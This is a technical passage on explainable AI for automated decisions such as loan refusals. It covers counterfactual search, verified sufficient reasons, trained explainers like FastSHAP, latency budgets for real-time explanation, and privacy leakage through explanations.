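Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the real application, $x'$ is a changed version of it, $y'$ is the target score, and $d$ measures how far apart the two applications are. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The program starts with a small $\lambda$, which favours small changes, and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

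Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating $d$ by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median) and adding up the results. This puts euros of income and numbers of missed payments on a common scale. It also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose the typical deviations are €11,000 for income, €4,000 for debt and one for missed payments. Raising the applicant's income from €21,000 to the average of €32,000 is then a distance of 1, moving her debt to the average is also 1, and reducing her missed payments from three to one is 2. The table shows the best choice for a target of 0.55 if the search can use only her own values and the averages.

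| λ | Best choice | Score | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Change nothing | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| 50 | Average income | 0.40 | 2.125 |
| 200 | Average income and payment record | 0.55 | 3.000 |

As the lender told her in its letter, neither an average income nor an average payment record is enough by itself. An average debt isn't enough either, whether alone (a score of 0.35), with an average income (0.45) or with an average payment record (0.48). Only changing her income and payment record together gets her the loan with two changes.

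The target must be chosen carefully because the squared term penalises overshooting as much as falling short. With a target of 0.51 and a large $\lambda$, the same search would change her debt and missed payments, because that gives a score of 0.48, which is closer to 0.51 than 0.55 is, but she would still be refused. A search over every possible income and debt could probably get much closer to 0.51, but the program should check the decision as well as the distance from the target.

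### Changes that are plausible and possible

The nearest approved application may describe a person who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When the search measured closeness by ordinary squared distance, it returned values such as 0.9 and −0.3 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When the value for race was valid, the search returned impossible earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

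Limits on each input would prevent these results, but they wouldn't rule out unlikely combinations of permitted values. The problem is worse for images, where the same kind of optimisation produces adversarial examples. These are pictures that the model classifies differently because of changes people can barely see. Such a picture is a counterfactual, but it gives a doctor no useful reason for a diagnosis. A search can therefore add a penalty for inputs that are unlike the real data.

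A plausible change may still be impossible for this applicant. She can try to earn more or repay some debt, but she can't undo a missed payment and may have to wait for it to leave her record. A program can keep such inputs fixed or, as with age, let them change in only one direction. If it keeps her missed payments fixed, no counterfactual remains among the values in the loan table, because average income and average debt together give only 0.45.

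These restrictions suit someone who wants advice about her next application. But someone who wants to contest the refusal could miss the most useful information, since the credit agency may have recorded the missed payments wrongly. The lender should therefore also search without these restrictions.

### Three kinds of search

Gradient search starts from random values and repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most improves the objective. It can get stuck at a solution that is better only than its close neighbours, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best result. Ten starting points, five values of $\lambda$ and 200 steps for each combination make 10,000 steps. If each step takes 6 milliseconds for a forward and a backward pass, the whole search takes one minute, or much less if the starting points are run in parallel.

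Mixed-integer programming describes the model, the distance and any restrictions as equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. This works for linear models, decision trees and many neural networks. A solver rules out regions of possible applications until it can prove that no counterfactual is closer than the best one it has found. It can also prove that no counterfactual exists, whereas a gradient search that finds nothing may have missed one.

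A pre-trained generator is a second model that learns from past cases how to turn a refused application into an approved one. Most of the computation happens in advance, so a new case takes one run of the generator and one call to the decision model to check the result.

| Method | What it needs | Time for one case | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Gradients | Often thousands of steps | None that the result is the closest, or that a failed search means there is no counterfactual |
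| Mixed-integer programming | The whole model, written as constraints | Hard to predict; can grow exponentially | The closest counterfactual for the chosen distance, or proof that there is none |
| Pre-trained generator | Past cases and training in advance | Often milliseconds | None, and some outputs may fail the check |

The lender can confirm a counterfactual from any of these methods with one model call, so it can use a fast search without risking a false statement about what would have passed. The slower solver is worth the extra time if the lender wants to say that a change is the smallest possible, or that nothing within the applicant's control would have helped.

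### Sufficient reasons and their link to counterfactuals

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are, and that would no longer do so if any input were removed from it. In the loan table, where each input has only two possible values, the applicant's income is a sufficient reason by itself, because all four rows that include it are refusals, with scores of 0.48, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Her missed payments are also sufficient, with scores of 0.45, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.30. Her debt is not, because with average values for the other inputs she would have scored 0.55 and been approved.

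These results hold only for the values in the table. An applicant with her income, no debt and no missed payments might score slightly more than 0.48 and pass, in which case income would no longer be sufficient. Whether a reason is sufficient therefore depends on how far the other inputs may vary.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* that sufficient reasons and counterfactuals determine each other. They define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision if they took other values, which is a counterfactual without the new values. Each sufficient reason is a minimal set containing at least one input from every contrastive explanation, and vice versa.

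The applicant has one contrastive explanation, income with missed payments. A sufficient reason must include at least one of these inputs, so the two reasons found above are income alone and missed payments alone. If the lender lowered its cut-off to 0.42, changing any two inputs would get her the loan, but changing only one would not. Each pair of inputs would then also be a sufficient reason, because it takes two inputs to include at least one from each of the three pairs.

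If a set of inputs guarantees the refusal, no change that leaves all of them unchanged can reverse it. Missed payments are a sufficient reason, so improving only her income and debt can't reverse the refusal. The restricted counterfactual search suggested this, and the sufficient reason proves it for the values in the table.

Debt appears in neither kind of explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the general rule that an input is in some sufficient reason exactly when it is in some contrastive explanation. Debt still has a Shapley value of −0.055 because it lowered her score, even though it made no difference to the decision. An applicant who saw only the attributions might spend a year paying off debt without changing the decision.

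The link also saves computation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that collecting contrastive explanations and working out the smallest sufficient reason from them is often faster than searching for that reason directly. For a decision tree with yes-or-no inputs, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can find every contrastive explanation in polynomial time, which keeps the work manageable as the tree grows. Finding them all is much harder for a neural network.

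### How a solver proves a reason

Nobody can test every possible income one at a time, so *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) translates the model into constraints and uses a solver to look for any input that keeps the chosen values but changes the decision. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the chosen values are sufficient to guarantee the decision.

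VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022), a system for neural networks, finds such a set by releasing the inputs one at a time. In the loan case, it might first let income vary. The applicant is still refused, so income can stay free. It then lets debt vary as well, and she is still refused. When it also lets missed payments vary, the solver finds an approved application, so missed payments must stay fixed and are the sufficient reason. If VeriX had released missed payments first and income last, it would have returned income instead.

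VeriX makes one solver query per input, and for each input it keeps in the reason, that query also produces a counterfactual. No input can be removed from the final reason, though a smaller reason may exist. VeriX considers only changes up to a chosen size. The explanations can be surprising. For a handwritten 2, Wu and colleagues found that the reason included dark background pixels as well as the white stroke, because whitening some of them could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3.

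A solver typically answers a query by calculating an upper limit on the score over the whole permitted range. If the limit is below the cut-off, the solver has proved that the refusal holds throughout that range. If the limit is too loose, the solver splits the range or the network into smaller cases and tries again. In a network of ReLU units, each unit that could either pass on its value or output zero can double the number of cases.

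Finding the smallest reason is even harder. To show that no set of five inputs out of 20 is sufficient, a program may have to find a counterexample for each of 15,504 sets. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that this difficulty remains even if a network combines only a small, fixed number of inputs at a time. In the worst case, the number of solver queries grows exponentially.

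### Network size and seconds per explanation

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) compared three ways of organising the queries, using the same solver for each. The first column gives times for one query per pixel, as in VeriX. The next gives times for testing pixels in batches, as in VeriX's successor, VeriX+. The paper's own method, FaVeX, switches between the two and reuses work from earlier queries. The times are averages for one image of a handwritten digit.

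| ReLU units (approximate) | Images | One pixel at a time | Batches | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| 100 | 100 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| 24,600 | 10 | 1,165 s | 1,027 s | 613 s |
| 230,000 | 3 | 7,980 s | 9,165 s | 4,447 s |

The lower two rows use a weaker definition because the solver often ran out of time. Under this definition, a pixel can be labelled "unknown" and allowed to vary in later queries. On the largest network, the average explanation contained 457 of the 784 pixels. The solver found a counterexample for 207 and didn't settle the other 249 or so. An explanation that takes over an hour and covers more than half the image is of little use to most people, though the 207 pixels may be informative. This network had about 17 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and its developers trained it to resist small changes to the image.

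*FAME* (2026) describes a faster method whose explanations are proven sufficient but may include pixels that a more exact solver could remove. It calculates a limit on the combined effect of a whole batch of pixels before releasing them, because pixels that seem irrelevant when tested separately may matter together. In the loan case, for example, changing income alone or missed payments alone leaves the refusal in place, but changing both reverses it. On four image networks, FAME took 5 to 9 seconds per explanation, compared with 14 to 185 for VeriX+. Using VeriX+ to remove the extra pixels from FAME's explanations brought the total to between 9 and 138 seconds.

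Loan applications have far fewer inputs than images, so a method that makes one query per input needs far fewer queries to explain a loan decision. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that VeriX's running time rose steeply as images grew. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), VeriX failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 neurons per layer, but did well on medical datasets.

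The network's design can also make guaranteed reasons easier to find. In an additive network, each input has its own small network and the model adds up their outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find the smallest sufficient reason. Suppose an applicant's score is 0.20 below the cut-off, and changing her three inputs could raise it by at most 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Fixing the third input is enough to keep her below the cut-off, because the other two can add only 0.15 together. On a credit dataset, the method took 133 seconds on average and returned reasons of about four inputs.

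Refaeli and colleagues extended this to networks that also combine inputs in pairs. If the pairs form small separate groups, their method still finds the smallest reason. On a German credit dataset, the method took 216 seconds on average and its reasons contained 31% of the inputs. Releasing inputs one at a time took between 27 and 51 minutes, depending on the order, and left 55% to 66% of the inputs in the reason. These proofs cover only small changes to the other inputs, so they don't show that an applicant would have been refused with a completely different debt.

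If each explanation takes 216 seconds, the lender would need 60 hours of computing a year to explain the 1,000 decisions that applicants ask about, and 250 days to explain all 100,000.

### Anchors and the risk of sampling

Anchors looks for similar rules without a solver. It starts with an empty rule and adds conditions, such as "income below €22,000", until nearly all the sampled applications that satisfy the rule get the same decision. The user sets the required share, for instance 95%. Wu and colleagues describe the result as almost sufficient, with no formal guarantee.

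Anchors needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model the lender can't inspect. If the lender tests 1,000 random applications that fit a rule and the model refuses them all, the lender can be 95% confident that the model would approve fewer than about 0.3% of such applications. At 2 milliseconds a call, the test takes 2 seconds. But the 0.3% depends on how the program draws its samples, and the exceptions may all belong to one group of people. Wu and colleagues give the example of a skin-disease model whose explanation mentions only the patient's lesions, although patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses.

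To test what happens when sampling replaces proof, Bassan and colleagues repeated their search with 1,000 evenly spaced samples in place of each solver query. This reduced the time on the credit data from 133 seconds to 5 and produced shorter reasons, but a solver could confirm only 31% of them as sufficient. The result shows that a lender relying on samples alone shouldn't tell an applicant that her income "guaranteed" the refusal. The experiment wasn't a test of Anchors, whose reasons are meant to hold only in a high percentage of cases.

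For many letters, a reason that almost always holds is good enough. A guaranteed reason has to hold for every permitted combination of inputs, including ones no real applicant would have, so it may need to include more inputs than an Anchors rule.

### Explaining the output of an optimiser

Some systems choose a plan instead of classifying a case. For example, a system might choose a work schedule that finishes a project as early as possible. People then tend to ask why it didn't choose a particular alternative. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) answers such questions with methods closely related to sufficient reasons.

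The program adds the user's alternative to the original problem as a new constraint and requires the new plan to be at least as good as the old one. If no plan meets all these requirements, a solver finds a set of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. A language model then puts the conflict into words.

In one example, a student asks why a six-semester degree plan doesn't put Programming Fundamentals in semester 4, a spring semester. The student must take it before two other courses, which run only in spring, and must complete one of those before a compulsory course that runs only in autumn. Taking Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 would delay the next course to semester 6 and the compulsory one to semester 7, after the plan ends.

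The solver found no conflict for semester 3, so the alternative was just as good. A language model given only the plan and the course data still produced the claim that semester 3 would break the prerequisite rules.

Lera-Leri and colleagues measured overhead as the time to find the conflict divided by the time to solve the original problem. For degree plans, it averaged close to 100%, though both steps usually took only about a hundredth of a second. A quarter of the explanations took more than twice as long to find as the plan. For project schedules, which are harder to solve, the overhead was mostly below 40%, with a median of 6.7%. The median time was 3.3 seconds to find an explanation and 31.2 seconds to find a schedule.

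These figures exclude the time the language model takes to write the answer. Lera-Leri and colleagues call this time negligible compared with the longest solving times, but it would probably account for most of the wait for a degree plan. The language model's answers were also incomplete, mentioning only about 85% of the relevant reasons even when the program gave it a graph of how the constraints were related.

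### Too many counterfactuals, and ones that expire

With 20 inputs, a refusal can have counterfactuals for up to 184,756 sets of inputs, none of which contains another, and many different values may work for each set. The lender therefore has considerable power over what the applicant learns, and could report a change in income while leaving out one that involves her race. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but that leaving race unchanged is not evidence that it is irrelevant.

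They suggest giving people several varied counterfactuals, which also makes it more likely that at least one is achievable. This reduces the problem, but the lender still chooses which ones to give. A fixed rule, such as always reporting the closest change overall and the closest one within the applicant's control, would limit that discretion. An auditor who wants to know whether race could have mattered would do better to list every contrastive explanation, which is practical for decision trees, or to use a solver to check whether changing race could ever have reversed the decision.

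A counterfactual may also no longer apply once the model is retrained. Suppose the applicant spends two years reaching an average income and payment record, as the European letter described, but the lender has since retrained its model and refuses her new application with a score of 0.49. The letter was accurate, since version 4.2 would have approved her, and the lender can prove this if it kept that version. That is a good reply if the letter was meant to let her contest the original refusal, but a poor one if she took it as advice, as many people would.

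The lender could reduce this risk by testing each counterfactual on the 20 retrained versions that it already uses to estimate confidence, and reporting only changes that pass on all of them. This takes 20 model calls, or 0.04 seconds, for each candidate. De Palma and colleagues mention research on counterfactuals that remain valid when a model's parameters change. These changes are usually larger than the current model requires, so some applicants would do more than they need to. The test also can't account for a new lending policy or a recession. A lender that wants people to rely on its letters could promise to honour each counterfactual for a fixed period, and accept that it would make some loans that its newer model would refuse.

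## How can an explanation arrive within the time a decision allows?

A loan applicant who asks why the lender refused her can wait a few minutes for a solver to work out the explanation. That is too long for a shopper applying for credit at an online checkout, or for a mobile network that adjusts its radio settings every 10 to 100 milliseconds. The operator of such a system can speed up the explanation, explain only some decisions, or send the decision first and the explanation later.

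### Working out the latency budget

On a busy system, requests spend time in a queue as well as in the model run, the explanation and the communication between components. If the deadline is $D$, the explanation can take at most

$$T_{\text{xai}} \le D - T_{\text{inf}} - T_{\text{comm}} - T_{\text{wait}}.$$

An engineer can measure how long the model run and the communication take on an idle system. The waiting time is harder to predict because it depends on the system's load, and producing explanations adds to that load.

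Suppose, with invented numbers, that a much larger lender uses the three-input loan model to offer credit at online checkouts and must answer within 50 ms. Communication takes 12 ms and each model call takes 2 ms. Filling in the eight-row table takes six extra calls, or 12 ms, because the lender already has the applicant's own score and can store the average applicant's. An explained decision then takes 12 + 2 + 12 = 26 ms, which seems to leave plenty of time.

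Now suppose that 50 applications arrive per second on average, at random moments, and that one processor handles them one at a time. Each explained decision occupies it for 14 ms, so it is busy 70% of the time. If every job takes the same time $s$ and the processor is busy for a share $\rho$ of the time, the average wait is

$$T_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}.$$

This gives 16 ms, compared with 0.1 ms if the lender explained nothing. The average total is 42 ms, which is within the limit, but a quarter of applicants wait more than 50 ms and 1% wait more than 117 ms. Without explanations, the slowest 1% would wait only slightly over 16 ms.

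Engineers usually set a time limit for the slowest 1% of requests as well as for the average. A control loop that runs every 10 ms makes 100 decisions a second, so if 1% of them are late, it misses one deadline a second on average. The chance of a delay also grows with the number of services a request depends on. If it depends on 20 services and each is independently late 1% of the time, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be late.

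### A measured budget on a mobile network

*XAI-on-RAN* measured such a budget on a test network with a commercial phone mounted on a remote-controlled robot. A neural network predicted the phone's download speed from measurements such as signal quality. The explanation software shared a graphics processor (GPU) with the prediction model and the network's signal processing. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

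| Explanation method | Time to explain | Total time | GPU in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 ms | 63% |
| Attention weights | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms | 70% |
| Attention and integrated gradients, 5 steps | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms | 73% |
| SHAP, 16 samples | about 15 ms | about 20.4 ms | about 86% |

The network already calculates attention weights to set how much it relies on each earlier moment, so reporting them takes little extra time. The SHAP row is an estimate because the researchers timed SHAP offline, not in the live loop. SHAP would miss a 10 ms deadline but easily meet a 100 ms one.

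With integrated gradients, the system takes 8.1 ms, which is 1.9 ms under the 10 ms deadline. Communication took about 0.2 ms because the components were on the same machine. The researchers estimate that it could take a few milliseconds over the network's message system, which might be enough to miss the deadline. They report no figures for the slowest 1% of cases, so it is also unclear how often the system would be late.

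*XAI-on-RAN* also tested how closely a linear formula built from each explanation matched the model near the current input, with 1 as a perfect match. Averaged over the five measurements in its chart, integrated gradients scored 0.62, attention 0.45 and SHAP 0.33. The paper's text ranks attention last, but both the chart and a separate comparison over time rank SHAP last. SHAP's low score may be largely due to the time limit, since its results varied from run to run with only 16 samples. If each measurement counts as one input, testing all 32 combinations of inputs would take only twice as many model runs and would probably still fit within a 100 ms loop.

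### Training a model to produce explanations

An amortised explainer is a second model that learns in advance to output explanations directly, so most of the computing happens before anyone asks for one. It can work with any type of model. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) points out that sampling forces a choice between accuracy and speed, and that shortcuts for particular types of model require careful design.

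Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, introduced the best-known version. FastSHAP first trains a surrogate, a network that estimates the original model's score when some inputs are missing. It then trains an explainer network to output an attribution $\phi_i(x)$ for every input of a case $x$. For random subsets $S$ of the inputs, training reduces

$$\Bigl(\hat v_x(S)-\hat v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2,$$

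where $\hat v_x(S)$ is the surrogate's score when it knows only the inputs in $S$. This is the same regression that KernelSHAP solves, except that KernelSHAP starts again for each applicant, while FastSHAP trains one network for all of them. An explanation then takes a single run of the explainer. Jethani and colleagues found it orders of magnitude faster than methods without a trained explainer.

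Stochastic amortisation trains the explainer on cheap, noisy estimates of the attributions. One random order of the loan inputs might give −0.10, −0.12 or −0.15 for income, but the average over all orders is the correct −0.115. If $\tilde\phi$ is such an estimate, $\phi$ is the true value and $g(x)$ is the explainer's output, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(x)-\tilde\phi)^2\bigr]=(g(x)-\phi)^2+\text{Var}(\tilde\phi).$$

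The explainer can't change the variance, so it minimises the error by learning the true value. This works only if the estimates are right on average. If they are consistently too high, the explainer learns values that are too high as well.

*LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) reduced the resources needed for training by combining FastSHAP's surrogate and explainer in one network. The table shows results for three of the paper's ten datasets. The error is the distance between the estimated and true attributions when each set is treated as a point in space.

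| Dataset | FastSHAP training | LightningSHAP training | FastSHAP error | LightningSHAP error | Permutation sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66 s | 98 s | 0.127 | 0.070 | 0.004 |
| Census income | 1,723 s | 911 s | 0.087 | 0.048 | 0.004 |
| Credit | 1,847 s | 720 s | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

LightningSHAP trained faster on the larger datasets and was more accurate on all three, but its errors were still 11 to 18 times those of permutation sampling. An exact calculation was not feasible for the credit data, so errors there were measured against careful estimates of the true values. In the loan case, an error of more than about 0.011 could reverse the order of missed payments and income, so LightningSHAP would be a poor choice for naming the principal reason for a refusal.

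The number of explanations after which the training pays for itself is

$$N=\frac{\text{training time}}{\text{old time per explanation}-\text{new time per explanation}}.$$

On the census data, a version of KernelSHAP took 6.16 seconds per explanation. LightningSHAP took 0.002 seconds after 911 seconds of training, so its total time was lower after about 148 explanations. DASP, which uses the structure of neural networks, took 0.028 seconds, so LightningSHAP would need about 35,000 explanations to make up its training time against DASP. Napolitano and Cagliero describe these as times for 1,000 cases, but their graphs of total time make sense only if each figure is for one case, as does their conclusion that LightningSHAP takes the least total time after a few tens of thousands of explanations.

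A lender with 1,000 requests a year would therefore take about two months to recover the training time if it switched from KernelSHAP, but 35 years if it switched from DASP. It would also have to train a new explainer whenever it changed its model. Napolitano and Cagliero simulated such changes with a 1999 dataset of network attacks, retraining the detector and its explainer every day. LightningSHAP's total computing time was up to 70% lower than FastSHAP's.

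Training an explainer saves computing time, and it may also be the only way to meet a deadline. But the explainer never runs the lender's model on the changed inputs, so it may be wrong about an unusual applicant with nothing to indicate the error. The lender could check a random 1% of its explanations overnight with permutation sampling, and use that slower method for any applicant who triggers the input warning.

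### Rule of Thumb

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, also move the work to an earlier stage, but they don't estimate Shapley values. Their method fits one formula to a set of decisions the system has already made:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr).$$

Here $C(x)$ is the system's output, $J$ is the set of inputs available to the formula, $f_j(x_j)$ is the number the formula assigns to the value of input $j$, and $G$ sets the prediction when no inputs are available. For classification, $F$ is an S-shaped curve that turns the sum into a probability. The program hides random inputs while fitting the formula, so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate from any subset. The importance of input $j$ is then $f_j(x_j)$, which can be computed without calling the original system again.

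Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb on a language model that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts, using a computer without GPU acceleration. The first explanation took 1,160 seconds, including fitting, and each later one took less than 0.1 ms. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. Explaining all 101 cases in their comparison would take about 19 minutes with Rule of Thumb and 37 hours with SHAP. In a test of plausibility, not fidelity, Rule of Thumb also agreed slightly better with the passages that law students had marked as important, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.74 for SHAP and 0.47 for random guessing.

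Rule of Thumb is faster than SHAP partly because it measures something different. It measures how much knowing an input helps to predict the decision, whereas SHAP replaces inputs and measures how the score changes. For one diabetes prediction, the patient's age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP but lowered it according to Rule of Thumb.

In the loan case, Rule of Thumb would give every applicant who earns €21,000 the same number for income, whatever their other inputs. Like the conditional version of SHAP, it could also give weight to an input the model doesn't use. It is therefore better suited to an outside auditor who has only a list of past decisions than to a lender that must describe the procedure it applied.

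### Graphics processors and stored explanations

Faster hardware can shorten the wait without making the explanation less accurate. In *GPUTreeShap*, Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) divided TreeSHAP's work into many small tasks that a GPU can do at the same time. One GPU was up to 19 times as fast as 40 CPU cores, and up to 340 times as fast for effects between pairs of inputs. Eight GPUs explained 1.2 million cases per second, a rate that Mitchell and colleagues estimate would take 6,850 CPU cores.

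Despite that figure, a single explanation may take longer than a microsecond, because GPUs are most efficient when they process many cases together, and the cases have to arrive first. At 50 applications per second, the checkout lender would need two seconds to collect a batch of 100. This is a good reason to measure small batches separately, as Tolay did in the study of attack detectors, which tested batches of 1 to 5,000 cases.

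Adding ordinary processors has a similar limitation if each one works on a different explanation. In the experiments for *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a server with 80 cores ran up to 30 processes in parallel, but a single SHAP explanation still took about 30 seconds on average, and about 90 seconds for more accurate models. A LIME explanation took about 0.1 seconds. Running processes in parallel reduced the time needed for the full set of explanations, but the SHAP calculations still took 27.6 days in total.

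A cache stores explanations for reuse. If two applicants have identical inputs, the lender can give both the same explanation with no loss of accuracy, provided the model, baseline and settings haven't changed. Suppose the loan model accepted only 20 bands of income, 20 bands of debt and six possible numbers of missed payments. The lender could calculate all 2,400 scores in 4.8 seconds and look up every explanation after that. With 20 detailed inputs, exact matches would be rare, and reusing a similar applicant's explanation would be risky, especially near the cut-off.

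A cache can also shorten the average time while doing little to speed up the slowest requests. If 90% of applicants have a stored explanation, the other 10% still need a full calculation, and the slowest 1% will probably be among them. The cache helps that 10% only by shortening the queue.

### Explaining only some decisions

The designers of *XAI-SDN* (2026), which detects floods of hostile network traffic, saved time by explaining only the traffic flows that the system flags as attacks. Processing a flow takes 0.0165 ms, and a SHAP explanation adds 0.5 ms. If a share $p$ of the flows needs explaining, the average time in milliseconds is

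$$T=0.0165+0.5p.$$

The system can handle 60,606 flows per second without explanations, and about 24,000 if it explains 5% of them. It explains the flows that are attacks, which made up 99.14% of the test data, so capacity fell to 1,953 flows per second. The designers had previously called the overhead negligible because they assumed that fewer than 5% of flows would be attacks, and they corrected that claim in the paper.

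Selective explanation works worst during an attack, when traffic is heavy and almost every flow needs explaining. Limiting explanations to 100 per second would keep them to at most 5% of the processor's time, however severe the attack. The administrator would see explanations for only a sample of the alerts, which should be enough if thousands of alerts have the same cause.

The half-millisecond explanation takes more than 300 times as long as the detector's 0.0015 ms prediction. Tolay warns that such ratios mean little without the actual times, since even a short explanation looks slow next to a very fast model. Half a millisecond is negligible at a checkout but far too long for some network equipment. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets a limit of 0.1 ms per flow, of which detection takes 0.0086 to 0.0373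 ms. An explanation as slow as *XAI-SDN*'s would take five times the full 0.1 ms.

A lender could explain only refusals, or only scores close to the cut-off. It would still need to keep the data for every decision, because an applicant who got a smaller loan than she wanted may ask for an explanation too.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

If the explanation can't meet the deadline, the system can send the decision at once and queue the explanation separately, as EASA's guidance allows in time-critical situations. Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge*, proposes this separation for a gateway that protects household and industrial devices. A small program in the operating system's core blocks or passes each data packet, while slower work, including detection and explanation, runs outside that program.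 Blocks expire after a set time and an administrator can reverse them, with stricter safeguards for devices such as medical monitors. The paper presents a design without measurements, so it doesn't show how much time this would save.

An explanation that arrives after the action can't prevent a mistake, so being able to reverse the action is essential. A shopper can apply for credit again if the explanation reveals an error in her credit file. But if the system has shut down a medical monitor, an explanation ten minutes later may be useless to the patient.

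Deferring the explanation also allows a slower, more accurate method. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) makes this point about security teams, who need fast explanations to respond to an attack but can use slower ones to investigate it later. The later explanations must use the model version and inputs stored in the decision record.

Another machine can produce the explanation while the first continues making decisions. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) describes the overhead of this as a weighted sum of computing time and communication time. For example, if a camera needs 400 ms to explain an image and a server needs 5 ms plus 60 ms for the transfer, the server is faster. But sending the image may defeat the purpose of a device that processes medical images locally to protect patients' privacy.

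### Small devices and energy

In *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations that could run on a small medical device. They planned for a chip with 512 kB of working memory, of which 184 kB would be free for explanations. Their network classified pictures of skin lesions, and they compared 67 versions of a heatmap that needs no second run of the network.

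Running the network and producing the basic heatmap took 43 to 45 ms for a batch of 16 images. The modified heatmaps in the main comparison added 0.005 to 0.2 ms per batch. Dehghani and colleagues measured these times on their experimental computer, not on the target chip, which could be much slower. The added times are also relative to the basic heatmap, so they don't show how much faster the device would run without any explanation.

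Making the heatmap smaller saved memory but not necessarily time. One compressed type needed an estimated 9 kB instead of 27.6 kB but added the most time, 0.2 ms. Reducing the heatmap from a 7-by-7 grid to a single value also cut its fidelity score from 0.94 to 0.05. Its stability score rose to a perfect 1.0, because a heatmap with only one value looks the same for every image.

None of these studies measured energy use. *XAI-on-RAN* reports how busy the GPU was, but not how much power it drew. Rawal and colleagues infer from the shorter running times that Rule of Thumb would reduce environmental impact. As a rough illustration, on a computer that draws 100 watts, one SHAP explanation taking 1,320 seconds would use 0.037 kWh, and 100,000 of them would use about 3,700 kWh. Fitting Rule of Thumb once, which takes 1,160 seconds, would use 0.032 kWh. Energy use on a battery-powered device would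 have to be measured, because memory access and radio transmission also use energy.

### The cost of protecting training data

Explanations can reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set. This is a serious leak if, for example, everyone in the set had a certain disease. A model often responds differently to cases it was trained on, which can make its explanations for those cases recognisably different, and an attacker can use that difference to identify them.

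*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. It measured the share of training images an attacker could recognise as training images while mistaking only 0.1% of other images for them. On one dataset, this share was 4.88% for integrated gradients and 45.44% for Anchors. For methods with adjustable settings, *DeepLeak* searched for settings that leaked less. For the others, it limited extreme attributions, set small ones to zero and added random noise. These defences reduced the shares to 0.34% and 14.16%.

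Ben Hmida and colleagues report that the defences reduced leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while reducing usefulness by no more than 3.3% on average. They measured usefulness by how little an explanation changed when the image changed slightly, so the 3.3% doesn't show how much fidelity the explanations lost. They acknowledge that added noise can improve this score by hiding small changes. In the loan case, noise of around 0.015 could reverse the order of income and missed payments.

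Finding the right settings took between 20 minutes and almost 28 hours for 20 trials. Gradient methods took the least time and Anchors the most. An operator does this work in advance, but may have to repeat it after retraining the model.

The study doesn't report how much delay protection adds to each explanation. Limiting a few attributions and adding noise should take almost no time, but using different explanation settings could add much more. For integrated gradients, using more steps reduced leakage. If the mobile network used ten steps instead of five and its explanation time doubled to 5.6 ms, the total would be about 10.9 ms, over the 10 ms deadline. For SHAP on images, dividing the picture into fewer regions reduced leakage and should also reduce model calls, but it gives a coarser explanation.

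If the system adds fresh noise each time it returns an explanation, an attacker can request the same explanation repeatedly and average the noise away. Storing the noisy explanation and returning the same copy prevents this and saves computing time.

### Matching the remedy to the deadline

The next table shows several remedies applied to the checkout service, which has a 50 ms deadline, assuming that the lender refuses 30% of applications and that a trained explainer takes 2 ms.

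| Design | Processor time per application | Processor busy | Slowest 1% take more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 ms | 10% | 16 ms |
| Exact explanation of every decision | 14 ms | 70% | 117 ms |
| Exact explanation of refusals only | 2 or 14 ms | 28% | 48 ms for refused applicants |
| Trained explainer for every decision | 4 ms | 20% | 22 ms |
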